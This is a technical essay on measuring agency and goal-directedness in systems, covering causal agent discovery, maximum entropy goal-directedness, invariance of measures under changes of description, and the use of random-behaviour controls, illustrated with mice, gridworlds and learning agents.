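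Two further experiments separate goals from means. In the first, the experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the slip rate, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. In the second, the experimenter removes all effects of the mouse's choice. If the mouse's rule still responds to changes elsewhere, those responses aren't for the sake of the choice's effects. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of some later variable, and that later variable counts as a utility.

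Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under several assumptions. The strongest are that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. This is more realistic for software than for an animal or a company.

The answer still depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct.

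| Variables in the model | Identified as the decision | Identified as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If a model omits the real decision, the procedure labels the variables which that decision directly affects as decisions. If a model omits the real utility, the procedure labels the variables that directly affect that utility as utilities. In all three models, someone makes a choice for a purpose, but the chosen variable and the purpose differ. Kenton and colleagues regard all three results as reasonable descriptions and call the choice of variables a frame, an idea that *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends to agency in general. To check how the result depends on the frame, a researcher can add plausible causes of the supposed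 decision and plausible effects of the supposed utility, then run the procedure again.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure also depends on which variables the analyst labels as mechanisms. It finds an agent in a version of their mouse example with mechanism variables but not in an essentially identical version without them, while MEG is the same for both.

### Coarser models

The number of agents can change with the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents when the model includes the critic's predictions and its error, and one when it omits them. A third model seems reasonable but treats only the critic as an agent. An analyst who used it would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings to get more reward.

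Jørgensen and colleagues give a criterion for whether a coarser model is legitimate. Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the outcome in coarser terms must give the same result as translating the intervention into coarser terms and applying it to the coarser model. They prove that the single-agent model of the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues had proposed without an argument, meets this criterion. So "two agents" and "one agent" can both be correct descriptions of the system, at different levels of detail.

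Coarse-graining can also make a system without agency appear to have it. For example, a mouse might have a fixed reflex to turn left at the smell of cheddar and right at the smell of brie. If the model records only "smells cheese", the mouse seems to change its rule whenever the mix of cheeses changes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no non-trivial agent can appear at the coarser level if the coarser model preserves all the information about a variable's direct causes and the underlying mechanisms never respond to one another.

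An analyst can test a group-level verdict by prediction. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens were divided among five countries, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a coarser model, which treated each country as a single agent with its own utility function. The baseline prediction was that nothing would change. Compared with this baseline, the coarser model reduced the error by 95.0% under a voting system that charges citizens for the costs their preferences impose on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. That failure is not conclusive, because the test used only one form of utility function and any single prediction will often miss a random outcome.

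### Moving the boundary between agent and environment

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. An analyst can count this step as part of the program or of its environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that this choice can change theoretical results about a program even though its behaviour stays the same.

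In his simplest example, two screens are equally likely. The only available action earns 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B, and the program predicts 0.5 for both. If the boundary lies at the original screens, the true values are 1 and 0, so the program's mean squared error is 0.25. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. Now suppose that shrinking the image makes the screens look identical, and the analyst counts this step as part of the environment. There is then only one screen, its reward is random with an average of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. The theorem now guarantees 0.5, which is the program's actual average reward in both cases.

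Jiang lists quantities that depend on the boundary, including the optimal policy and the value of each action under that policy. The average reward of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can measure it by running the policy. At the most extreme boundary, the state of the computer's random number generator counts as observable by a player. No randomness remains, so the optimal policy can be based on every future event.

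Behaviour that is optimal at one boundary can be useless as a guide at another. Jiang describes a game that ends in one of two rooms, each with a different winning button. A player that can tell the rooms apart always wins, so its earlier moves don't matter. A player without that information should use those moves to make one room more likely, and would learn nothing useful by copying the better-informed player.

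Agency measures that compare a system with a competent goal-seeker also have this problem. Suppose the cheese is on the left 80% of the time and a mouse with no sense of smell always goes left. If the MEG model lets the decision depend on the cheese's location, the mouse looks like one that goes the right way 80% of the time, and it scores 0.19. If the model leaves the location out of what the mouse can observe, going left is the single best policy and the score is 0.69. An analyst should therefore find out what the system can detect, for example by varying an input and watching for a response. If that remains unclear, they should report the score for each plausible boundary.

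### Changing the situations a system meets

MEG averages over the situations a policy actually encounters, so one early choice can determine the score. Suppose two policies differ only at a fork between two equally promising rooms. Both would make ten correct two-way choices in a row in the left room and choose at random in the right room. The policy that turns left scores 6.9 nats, and the one that turns right scores 0.

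The choice of test environments also affects the measured result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the language model agents chose fewer optimal actions as grids became larger or had more obstacles. Distance to the goal made a significant difference only in the larger grids. An average over all grids would therefore depend on how many of each type the experimenter included.

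Intervening on the environment can distinguish goals that ordinarily produce the same behaviour. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left and a mouse that always goes to the cheese behave identically, and both score 0.69 whether the target is the left side or the cheese. If the experimenter places the cheese at random, each mouse scores 0.69 only for the target it actually follows.

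AI developers face this problem when a system learns a proxy goal that matched the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" as a move from training environments that mostly don't distinguish the two goals to deployment environments that mostly do. An analyst who measures agency only in the training environments may get a high score for both goals, so they should add environments in which the goals require different actions.

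MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. This would differ from the method of Kenton and colleagues, which gives the system a chance to adapt to each change. Most AI systems stop learning after training, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the training process is usually an agent and the resulting policy is not. An experimenter could still move the cheese and recompute MEG to find which goal best predicts the frozen policy. Any average would depend on how often the experimenter used each placement, so the scores for each one should be reported separately.

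## Invariance as a requirement on a definition

A sensitivity analysis covers only the descriptions an analyst thinks to try. An analyst who recomputes a score for ten target variables can still miss an eleventh that would reverse the verdict. For some changes of description, a stronger option is to define the measure so that the change cannot affect the score. A single proof then covers every case, and analysts no longer have to defend their choice of description.

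Such a requirement consists of a set G of transformations and a demand on the measure m. Each transformation g turns one description x of a system into another description g(x), and the demand is

m(g(x)) = m(x) for every g in G and every x

For the mouse and the cheese, x contains the causal model, the utility function and the mouse's policy. One possible g rewrites the utilities +1 and −1 as 100 and 0 and changes nothing else. The transformations in G usually form a group, which means G also contains the reversal of each transformation and the result of applying any two in a row.

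G is hard to choose because too few transformations leave scores dependent on notation, while too many force systems that really differ to get the same score.

### Three proved properties of MEG

MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing a utility function U with aU + b, for any numbers a and b with a ≠ 0, leaves the MEG of every policy unchanged. A policy with average utility u under the old function has average utility au + b under the new one, so policies that had equal averages still do. The most random policy at each level of average utility is therefore the same, and so is the MEG.

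A simpler definition that put U directly into the standard formula for a noisy goal-seeker would not have this property. That formula makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to its average utility. With utilities of +1 and −1, the modelled mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.88. If the real mouse always goes towards the cheese, the expected log probability is ln 0.88, or −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises the modelled probability to 0.98 and the expected log probability to −0.018, so the mouse scores as more goal-directed only because the analyst chose larger numbers. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, doubling instead lowers the expected log probability from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than the −0.69 for guessing, because the model has become overconfident. MEG avoids both results by fitting the parameter β. When the utilities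 double, the best β for the 0.8 mouse halves from ln 2 to (ln 2)/2, and the model policy stays the same.

The second property is a pair of bounds:

0 ≤ MEG ≤ Σ_D ln |D|

The score cannot be negative, because uniform guessing is always among the model policies. It cannot exceed the upper bound, because no log probability is greater than zero. A policy that acts uniformly at random scores exactly 0, although an estimate from a short record of its behaviour may differ from 0. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

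Third, MEG is zero if the decisions have no causal influence on anything the utility depends on. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. A mouse that always finds the cheese makes moves that are perfectly correlated with the cheese's location, but it scores 0 if the utility depends only on that location, because it cannot change where the cheese is. By the same reasoning, adding a bonus of 5 to the utility whenever the cheese is on the left raises every policy's average by the same amount and leaves the score unchanged.

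A drawback of the first property is that it allows a to be negative, which reverses the goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of utility fixes utilities only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying utilities by a positive number or adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged, but flipping their sign reverses them. MEG nevertheless gives 0.19 both to a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and to one that does so with probability 0.2.

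MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and consistently terrible performance is no accident either. For readers who disagree, they offer a signed alternative:

signed MEG = MEG × sign( E_π[U] − E_uniform[U] )

The two mice then score +0.19 and −0.19. Positive rescaling still has no effect, but negative rescaling reverses the sign. The change matters only if the analyst specifies the utility function, because a search over all utility functions of a target includes both U and −U, and the maximum comes from whichever one gives a positive score.

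### Two names for one action

None of these properties concerns the list of actions. Suppose an analyst describes the 0.8 mouse in slightly more detail, splitting "towards the cheese" into "towards, left foot first" and "towards, right foot first" but leaving "away" as a single action. Nothing else in the model depends on which foot leads. The new score follows from the definition of MEG.

Both versions of "towards" have the same average utility, so the most random model policy divides its probability equally between them. The best model gives 0.4 to each version and 0.2 to "away", for an expected log probability of

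0.8 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −1.055

Uniform guessing now gives each action a probability of 1/3, and ln ⅓ is −1.099. The score, which is the difference, falls from 0.19 to 0.044 nats. It doesn't matter which foot the mouse favours, since the model gives both versions the same probability. The mouse behaves exactly as before, but random guessing would now take it towards the cheese two-thirds of the time instead of half, so its success rate of 0.8 is a smaller improvement over guessing.

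Other measures with a random baseline have the same weakness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its capability that a system actually uses:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return within the system's capabilities − random return)

If the mouse can find the cheese every time, the 0.8 mouse scores (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6 with two actions. Adding the duplicate action raises the random return to 1/3 and lowers the score to 0.4. The table extends the calculation to other lists of actions.

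| Actions towards / away | Random rate of going towards | MEG | Signed MEG | Everitt and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.6 |
| 2 / 1 | 0.67 | 0.044 | +0.044 | 0.4 |
| 4 / 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 / 1 | 0.91 | 0.055 | −0.055 | −1.2 |
| 1 / 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.46 | 0.7 |

If the action "towards" is given four names, the mouse does no better than chance. With ten names, both signed measures classify the mouse as avoiding the cheese, though it seeks it. Splitting "away" instead more than doubles MEG. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, giving "towards" two names lowers MEG from 0.69 to 0.41, because the mouse's policy is no longer the only optimal one.

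### Possible repairs

An obvious repair is to merge actions that have the same effect. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a similar problem in learning programs that are rewarded for acting unpredictably to encourage exploration. If two of three actions lead to the same place, a program that chooses uniformly will go there two-thirds of the time and explore the alternative less. Baram and colleagues therefore reward unpredictability in the next state instead of the action. In an environment without chance, this amounts to merging all actions that lead to the same next state. For the mouse, merging restores the score of 0.19, as long as the analyst's states don't record which foot went first. If they do, the two actions lead to different states and remain separate.

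Merging options can also be a mistake. Suppose the mouse faces three doors, and two of them open into the chamber with the cheese. A mouse that picks doors at random will find the cheese two-thirds of the time, so success really is weaker evidence of a goal, and 0.044 is a reasonable score. Merging the two doors because they lead to the same chamber would raise the score to 0.19. A list of three options doesn't show whether two of them are separate doors or two names for one movement.

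An explicit reference distribution can distinguish them. The analyst states how a mouse without a goal would act, instead of assuming uniform guessing. For the three doors, the reference gives each door 1/3. For the leading foot, it gives 1/4 to each version of "towards" and 1/2 to "away". The model policies are then the ones with the lowest entropy relative to the reference, Σ π ln(π/reference). The scores are 0.044 for the doors and 0.19 for the feet.

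Halpern and Koller prove a general result behind this repair in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. It concerns methods that start from a prior and, among the distributions that fit the available information, choose the one closest to the prior in relative entropy. Such a method gives the same conclusions in two descriptions exactly when the two priors correspond, meaning that the pieces of a split state have the same total probability as the original state. Maximum entropy is the special case with a uniform prior, so its conclusions stay the same when every state splits into the same number of pieces. MEG behaves the same way here. If the analyst also splits "away" by leading foot, the score returns to 0.19.

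The reference distribution is a new modeling choice, but it concerns the mouse rather than the notation. An experimenter could estimate it by watching mice that cannot smell the cheese. Everitt and colleagues use a comparable baseline in an experiment where a language model measures blocks and tries to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The baseline stacks two randomly chosen blocks, so adding a second command for the same move would not affect it.

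### Conventions and substantive differences

A convention is a feature of the description that could change while every fact about the system stayed the same. The unit and zero point of a utility scale are conventions, and so are the names of the actions. The sign of the utility, the number of doors and what the mouse can smell are facts about the system. An agency measure should be invariant to changes of convention, but it should usually be allowed to vary with these facts.

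Measurement theory has a formal version of this distinction. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts the psychologist S. S. Stevens's argument that, because inches and centimetres represent length equally well, researchers should use only statistics that don't change between legitimate representations. In *Measurement, empirical meaningfulness and three-valued logic* (1959), the philosopher Patrick Suppes applied the idea to statements. He proposed that a statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsehood stays the same under every appropriate transformation. The appropriate transformations depend on the quantity. For temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, both the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. For the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, while probabilities allow no transformation.

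Meaningful statements can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* repeats an example from the mathematician Fred Roberts, in which a person claims to be heavier than a zoo's elephant. The claim passes Suppes's test, since switching from kilograms to pounds leaves it just as false. Saying that a room is twice as warm as the air outside is meaningless, because whether it is true depends on the thermometer's scale.

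The same test works for verdicts about agency, such as "the 0.8 mouse is more goal-directed than a mouse that tosses a coin", with MEG as the measure. Rescaling the utilities can't change whether this statement is true, but giving an action more names can. With two actions, the 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 and the coin-tossing mouse scores 0, so the statement is true. If "towards" has four names, the scores become 0 and 0.22, which makes it false. If the names of actions are a convention, the statement is meaningless until somebody fixes the baseline.

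In *Empirical meaningfulness, measurement-dependent constants, dimensional analysis*, Dzhafarov objects that this criterion rules out less than it seems to. Any unambiguous statement that fails the test can be reworded to pass it, by mentioning whatever depends on the choice of scale. For example, "The mouse scores 0.19 when the only actions are towards and away" is true whatever list of actions the speaker prefers. But rewording doesn't make the score comparable with one from another list, unless there is a rule for converting between them.

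A change of notation can also alter the hypothesis under test. Recoding moves from "left or right" to "towards or away" changes the always-left mouse's score for its own move, because only the first coding can express the goal of going left. To keep the score the same, the analyst also has to translate the utility for "left" into one that depends on both the recoded move and the cheese's location.

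### Bertrand's paradox

Invariance can sometimes select an answer as well as protect it from arbitrary choices. The best-known attempt to use it this way concerns a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. What is the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

| What is uniformly distributed | Probability |
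|---|---|
| The distance from the chord to the centre | 1/2 |
| The angle at which the chord meets the circumference | 1/3 |
| The chord's midpoint over the area of the circle | 1/4 |

Many writers concluded that the question has no definite answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pointed out that the question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, and argued that any definite answer therefore can't depend on either. He pictured somebody tossing long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. Requiring the same distribution for a smaller circle inside the first rules out 1/3. Requiring the same distribution for a circle slightly to one side also rules out 1/4, which leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and 128 successful tosses agreed with the predicted distribution of lengths.

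Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the same symmetries can produce any of Bertrand's three answers. The effect of moving the circle depends on how the chords are produced. If a straw stays put while the circle moves, the chord gets a new midpoint. But suppose someone throws darts evenly across the floor and, for each dart that lands inside the circle, draws the chord whose midpoint is the dart. This procedure also works the same way for circles of every size and position, and it gives the answer 1/4. On Drory's account, the straw experiment confirms an answer for straws, and the question about "random" chords still has to specify how the chords are selected.

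Defining "random" actions raises the same difficulty. A mouse without a goal might choose with equal probability among named actions, directions or doors, and each possibility gives a different baseline. We can't use symmetry to choose between these baselines without some account of how mice without goals move.

### Invariance is easy to get

A measure that assigns the same number to every system is invariant under every transformation. If that number is zero, the measure also satisfies MEG's third property and both inequalities in the second, and only the requirement that a uniquely optimal policy reach the upper bound rules it out. An invariance proof is therefore of little use without a proof that the measure distinguishes between systems that ought to differ.

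Taking the maximum or minimum over all descriptions can lead to the same result. A mouse's highest MEG over all ways of splitting its actions is invariant by construction. But with 99 names for "away", the 0.8 mouse's MEG is 3.2 nats, and adding more names raises it without limit. The coin-tossing mouse's MEG also grows without limit, so the maximum is infinite for both. The minimum is no better, because some way of splitting the actions brings any mouse's MEG to zero or as close to it as we like.

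Halpern and Koller prove that a similar collapse is unavoidable for inference about probabilities. In their example, we know nothing about an object, and maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that it is "colourful". If we instead describe the object by whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, seven of the eight combinations include a colour, so the probability becomes 7/8. If another rule gives "colourful" the same probability α in every description, then "red", "blue" and "green" must each have probability α too, because we could equally have started with any of them. If an object can have only one colour, "red, blue or green" has probability 3α. But it means the same as "colourful", so 3α must equal α, which makes α zero.

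They show that any fully invariant method, given only facts that are certain, can conclude only that a statement is certain, impossible or somewhere in between. Such a method also can't assume that unrelated facts are independent. They recommend asking for invariance only under a limited set of reasonable changes, which could include refining "colourful" into particular colours but not turning "red" into "sparrow". But they don't think this excuses every dependence on language. It would be odd if two observers with different sensors disagreed about the distance to a tree before either had observed anything.

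### Integrated information as a precedent

Integrated information theory identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with a number called Φ, which it treats as a property of the system itself, like mass or charge. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, examine whether the formula for Φ can support this claim.

To compute Φ, an analyst first needs a graining, which is a list of components, a set of states for each component and a length for each time step. The analyst assumes that all past states were equally likely and measures how much information the present state gives about them. The analyst then compares this with the information the parts give separately, using whichever division into parts makes the difference smallest. Since the result must not depend on an observer's choice of graining, the theory prescribes the graining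 with the highest Φ.

Barrett and Mediano point out that the comparison needs a distance between states, and that there is no single natural distance for components that aren't just on or off. Simulations of related measures show that such choices can greatly change the results, even for small systems. They also point out that past states can't be assumed equally likely for a quantity without definite limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, because no uniform distribution covers an unlimited range.

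The third gap is that the formula needs the probability of the next state given the present one, but in many grainings that probability also depends on earlier states. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the analyst records only whether it is above a threshold. A number just above the threshold has an even chance of leaving the upper range at the next step, while a number far above it has no chance of doing so. The record "above" doesn't distinguish these cases, so the probability of staying above has no definite value. Because the theory takes a maximum over all grainings, one such graining leaves Φ undefined for the whole system.

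Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021 that the formula might work if it used entire future trajectories instead of only the next state. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, answer that the problem remains because the formula still requires predicting one part of the system without knowing another part's present state. Assigning probabilities to that state doesn't settle the prediction if the past also matters. They conclude that the theory's formula gives no output for brains, and that nobody has computed it for any real physical system. Experimenters have computed substitutes instead, and in simple models these often move in different directions when the same parameter changes. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a formula based only on a system's present state might avoid the problem, but they take no position on whether the formula can be successfully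 revised.

MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that MEG is independent of the observer, so these gaps matter less for it. But it would have similar gaps if somebody tried to define it as a property of the system alone. They assume that every variable has finitely many values. If a mouse can run at any speed, the analyst must divide the speeds into bands before computing a score. Bands of equal width in speed give a different random baseline from bands of equal width in travel time.

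## Random behaviour as a test: when the score should be zero

A measure can be invariant under every change of convention and still indicate goals where there are none. An analyst can check for this by applying the measure to behaviour that certainly has no goal, such as moves chosen at random.

### Negative and positive controls

Laboratory scientists routinely include tests with a known answer in their experiments. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a layer that can protect them from antibiotics. Some samples, the negative controls, get no compound, so biofilm should grow freely. Others, the positive controls, get an antibiotic known to prevent biofilm completely. If either control gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds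 may be unreliable.

In 2010, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology, where researchers often can't run experiments. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that a valid negative control in this sense has no causal link of the kind under study but is open to the same biases as the real comparison.

For an agency measure, the first condition means the control system has no goal. The second means the control should match the real system in everything else that could raise the score, including the environment, the available actions, the length of the record and the search for goals. A mouse that tosses a coin 1,000 times is therefore a poor control for a mouse observed ten times.

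Analysts need positive controls to detect missed agency, as well as negative controls to detect false positives, because a measure that always returns zero passes every negative control.

### A random walk in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested their measure on a triangle that made 100 uniformly random moves. The device mixture scored 141.64 and the agent mixture 144.11. The gap of 2.47 nats gives odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of "device", or a probability of 0.92.

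The measure did not classify noise as an agent, but 0.92 indicates high confidence about a run that neither mixture predicts well. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 gives a score of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either mixture's score. The calculation assumes that every run comes from one of the two mixtures, so their probabilities must add up to one even when both predict badly.

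The device mixture did less badly because it can come closer to uniform guessing. A device can give all four moves a probability of 1/4 in every situation. A modelled goal-seeker moves uniformly only if its error rate is 3/4 where one move is best and 1/2 where two are, so no single rate makes it uniform everywhere. Orseau and colleagues found that the best compromise was about 0.6. The device score also improved by 2 nats compared with guessing because the triangle happened to go right next all four times it faced a wall after trying to move up.

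Suppose the analyst adds uniform guessing as a third hypothesis, "neither", and gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/3. The probabilities become 95% for "neither", 5% for "device" and 0.4% for "agent". The odds still favour "device" over "agent" by 12 to 1, but they no longer look like a finding about the triangle. The analyst could instead count uniform guessing as one more device, since it is an input-output rule that ignores its input. If that rule gets half the device weight, the probability of "device" rises to 99%, but "device" then covers both systems that react to their surroundings and systems that ignore them.

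A separate "neither" hypothesis also limits false positives. Let u be the probability of a run under uniform guessing. If the moves really are uniform, the average of the ratio M_agent/u over all possible runs is

Σ u × (M_agent / u) = Σ M_agent = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 20 or more at most one time in 20. So if an analyst says "agent" only when the agent mixture beats "neither" by at least 20 to 1, at most 5% of random runs will be called agents, whatever goals and weights the mixture contains. This limit doesn't apply to the comparison with devices, because the devices may predict some random runs worse than the agents do. Orseau and colleagues report a single random run, which is not enough to show how often that happens.

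### MEG and increasingly random policies

A uniformly random policy has a MEG of zero. MacDermott and colleagues also tested how MEG changes as a policy becomes more random. They used CliffWorld policies that choose a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise, and raised ε in steps.

| ε | Score for the actual reward | Score for the goal found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
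| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The analyst knows the correct order of the policies in advance, so this series is a positive control as well as a negative one. The scores follow that order except at the bottom of the middle column, where the score rises slightly from ε = 0.8 to ε = 0.9.

For a fixed utility function, MEG is zero whenever a policy earns the same average utility as acting at random, even if the policy isn't random. A policy that heads for a goal beside a cliff but often slips could lose enough utility to score zero. With slightly more noise, it could do worse than random, which MEG also counts as goal-directedness. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Negative controls*, an article on the limits of that method, warns that a result near zero can come from opposing biases that cancel out.

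### Why short random records score above zero

MacDermott and colleagues calculated these scores from the policies themselves. An analyst who has only a record of behaviour faces another problem, because random behaviour rarely looks perfectly random in a short record.

Suppose a mouse tosses a coin to decide whether to go towards the cheese, and the analyst watches ten trials. In only about a quarter of such records does the mouse go towards the cheese exactly five times. In the rest, some model policy predicts the record better than guessing does, so the score is positive. If the mouse goes towards the cheese seven times, a model with p = 0.7 gives a score of 0.08 nats per decision, and if it goes three times, a model with p = 0.3 gives the same score. The average over all possible records is 0.053 nats, although the true MEG of the mouse's policy is zero.

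This bias follows a general rule. When an analyst fits k parameters that the true model doesn't need, the total log-likelihood rises by about k/2 nats on average, so the score per decision is too high by about

k / (2n)

for n decisions. With k = 1 and n = 10 this is 0.05, close to the exact figure. If the model can set the mouse's probability of going left separately for each location of the cheese, k is 2 and the bias doubles.

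The rule breaks down when k is not much smaller than n. If nearly every move in a record leads to a new square, a flexible utility function can reward the squares that the system happened to visit, so random behaviour may score close to the maximum. Leaving the system's own actions out of the target doesn't stop a utility function over squares from fitting chance patterns in a short record. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as another safeguard.

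They nevertheless describe the estimate from recorded behaviour as unbiased and consistent. It is consistent, since the error shrinks to zero as the record grows. It would be unbiased if the analyst had fixed the model policy in advance. But MEG takes the maximum over model policies, and using the same record to choose the best one and to score it favours policies that fit the noise. If Â(π′) is the improvement over guessing in the record, then

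E[ max Â(π′) ] ≥ max E[ Â(π′) ] = MEG

where both maxima run over the model policies. For the coin-tossing mouse, the left side is 0.053 and the right side is 0.

An analyst can remove the upward bias by choosing the model policy on one half of the record and scoring it on the other, because no policy fixed beforehand can beat uniform guessing on average when the behaviour is uniformly random. Signed MEG also averages zero for the coin-tossing mouse, because accidental seeking and avoiding cancel out, but the score from a single record can still be far from zero.

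### Building a null distribution

Even after correcting the average, the analyst needs a null distribution to tell whether a particular score could be an accident. This is the range of scores that behaviour without a goal produces. For ten coin tosses, the analyst can calculate it exactly.

| Moves towards the cheese, out of ten | Score per decision | Share of random records that score at least this |
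|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 or 6 | 0.02 | 75% |
| 3 or 7 | 0.08 | 34% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 1 or 9 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 0 or 10 | 0.69 | 0.2% |

A mouse that goes towards the cheese in eight of ten trials scores 0.19, but at least one in ten mice moving at random would score that high. A mouse that goes towards the cheese in 80 of 100 trials gets the same score, but only about one in a billion mice moving at random would score that high over 100 trials.

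In larger environments the analyst has to simulate the null distribution by generating perhaps 1,000 random records, with the same length and starting positions as the real record, and running the whole calculation on each, including the search for a goal. Leaving out the search would make the random scores too low and the real score look too impressive.

The analyst also has to decide what kind of randomness to use. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.19 because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese is on the left in eight of ten trials, only 11% of coin-tossing mice score as high. But if the analyst shuffles the mouse's moves among the trials, the record and the score never change. Shuffling keeps the mouse's preference for the left but removes any link between its moves and the cheese's location, so the unchanged score shows that the record contains no evidence of such a link.

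Shuffling is less suitable when each move affects later ones. The analyst must then run the shuffled moves in the environment to see where they lead. Shuffling also removes simple habits, such as a tendency to keep going in the same direction. A triangle with this habit covers more ground than its shuffled version and might reach more balloons without aiming for any. A better control would move at random but repeat its last move as often as the real triangle does.

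Bots and colleagues describe a method for calibrating epidemiological results against many imperfect controls. Schuemie and colleagues, who developed it, used 37 negative controls in one application and 67 in another. They fitted a normal distribution to the control estimates and judged the result of interest against that distribution instead of a theoretical one centred on no effect. The same framework creates artificial positive controls. For example, doubling the cases in a negative control should produce a measured risk ratio of 2.

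An analyst measuring agency could take random runs and replace 10%, 20% or 30% of the moves with the best moves towards one balloon. The score should rise with the percentage, and the lowest percentage at which it clearly exceeds the null distribution shows how weak a tendency the measure can detect. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to define a null result in advance, which here means setting the cut-off before scoring the real system.

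### When random behaviour is also optimal

Rajcic and Søgaard describe cases in which random behaviour is also optimal. In the first, a mouse may be looking for cheese, but there is none, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the no-cheese case shows that the definition behind MEG is too permissive, because any system would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues' proof that MEG is zero without causal influence seems to answer this objection. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that environment, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

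The reply is correct about the ranking, but it doesn't make the score permissive, because a score of zero means there is no evidence of a goal. A mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there and an indifferent mouse both score zero because the analyst can't tell them apart in this environment. The analyst can add cheese and measure again.

For the black hole, Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how the analyst formalises the case. The proof assumes that the diagram has no path from the mouse's move to anything the utility depends on, but an analyst might draw one here. Even then, MEG is zero if the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, because every policy has the same average utility. If the target also includes the route, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, but for the different goal of going left.

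Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the capability-based measure of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases. But with no cheese, the best return equals the random return, so the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

The no-cheese case is a bigger problem for the agent-or-device probability. Suppose the analyst adds a fifth balloon, sealed behind walls, to the list of goals. Every move is equally good for reaching it, so a modelled goal-seeker with that goal moves uniformly at random. The agent mixture now contains uniform guessing with a weight of 1/5. On the 100-step random walk, its score improves from 144.11 to about 140.2, which beats the device mixture's 141.64. The result changes from 92% "device" to about 80% "agent". If random behaviour were included as a third hypothesis, "neither", then "agent" would get only about 16%. An analyst should therefore remove unreachable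 goals from the list or include the third hypothesis.

### Looking for goals inside a network

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) train classifiers to recognise how a policy came about. One classifier distinguishes uniformly random policies from policies that are optimal for a randomly chosen reward function. The goal-directedness score is the classifier's odds that a policy is of the second kind, so random behaviour is part of the definition. The comparison works only in some environments. When Xu and Rivera made the effects of actions random and unstructured, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over all policies, which makes them hard to tell from random ones.

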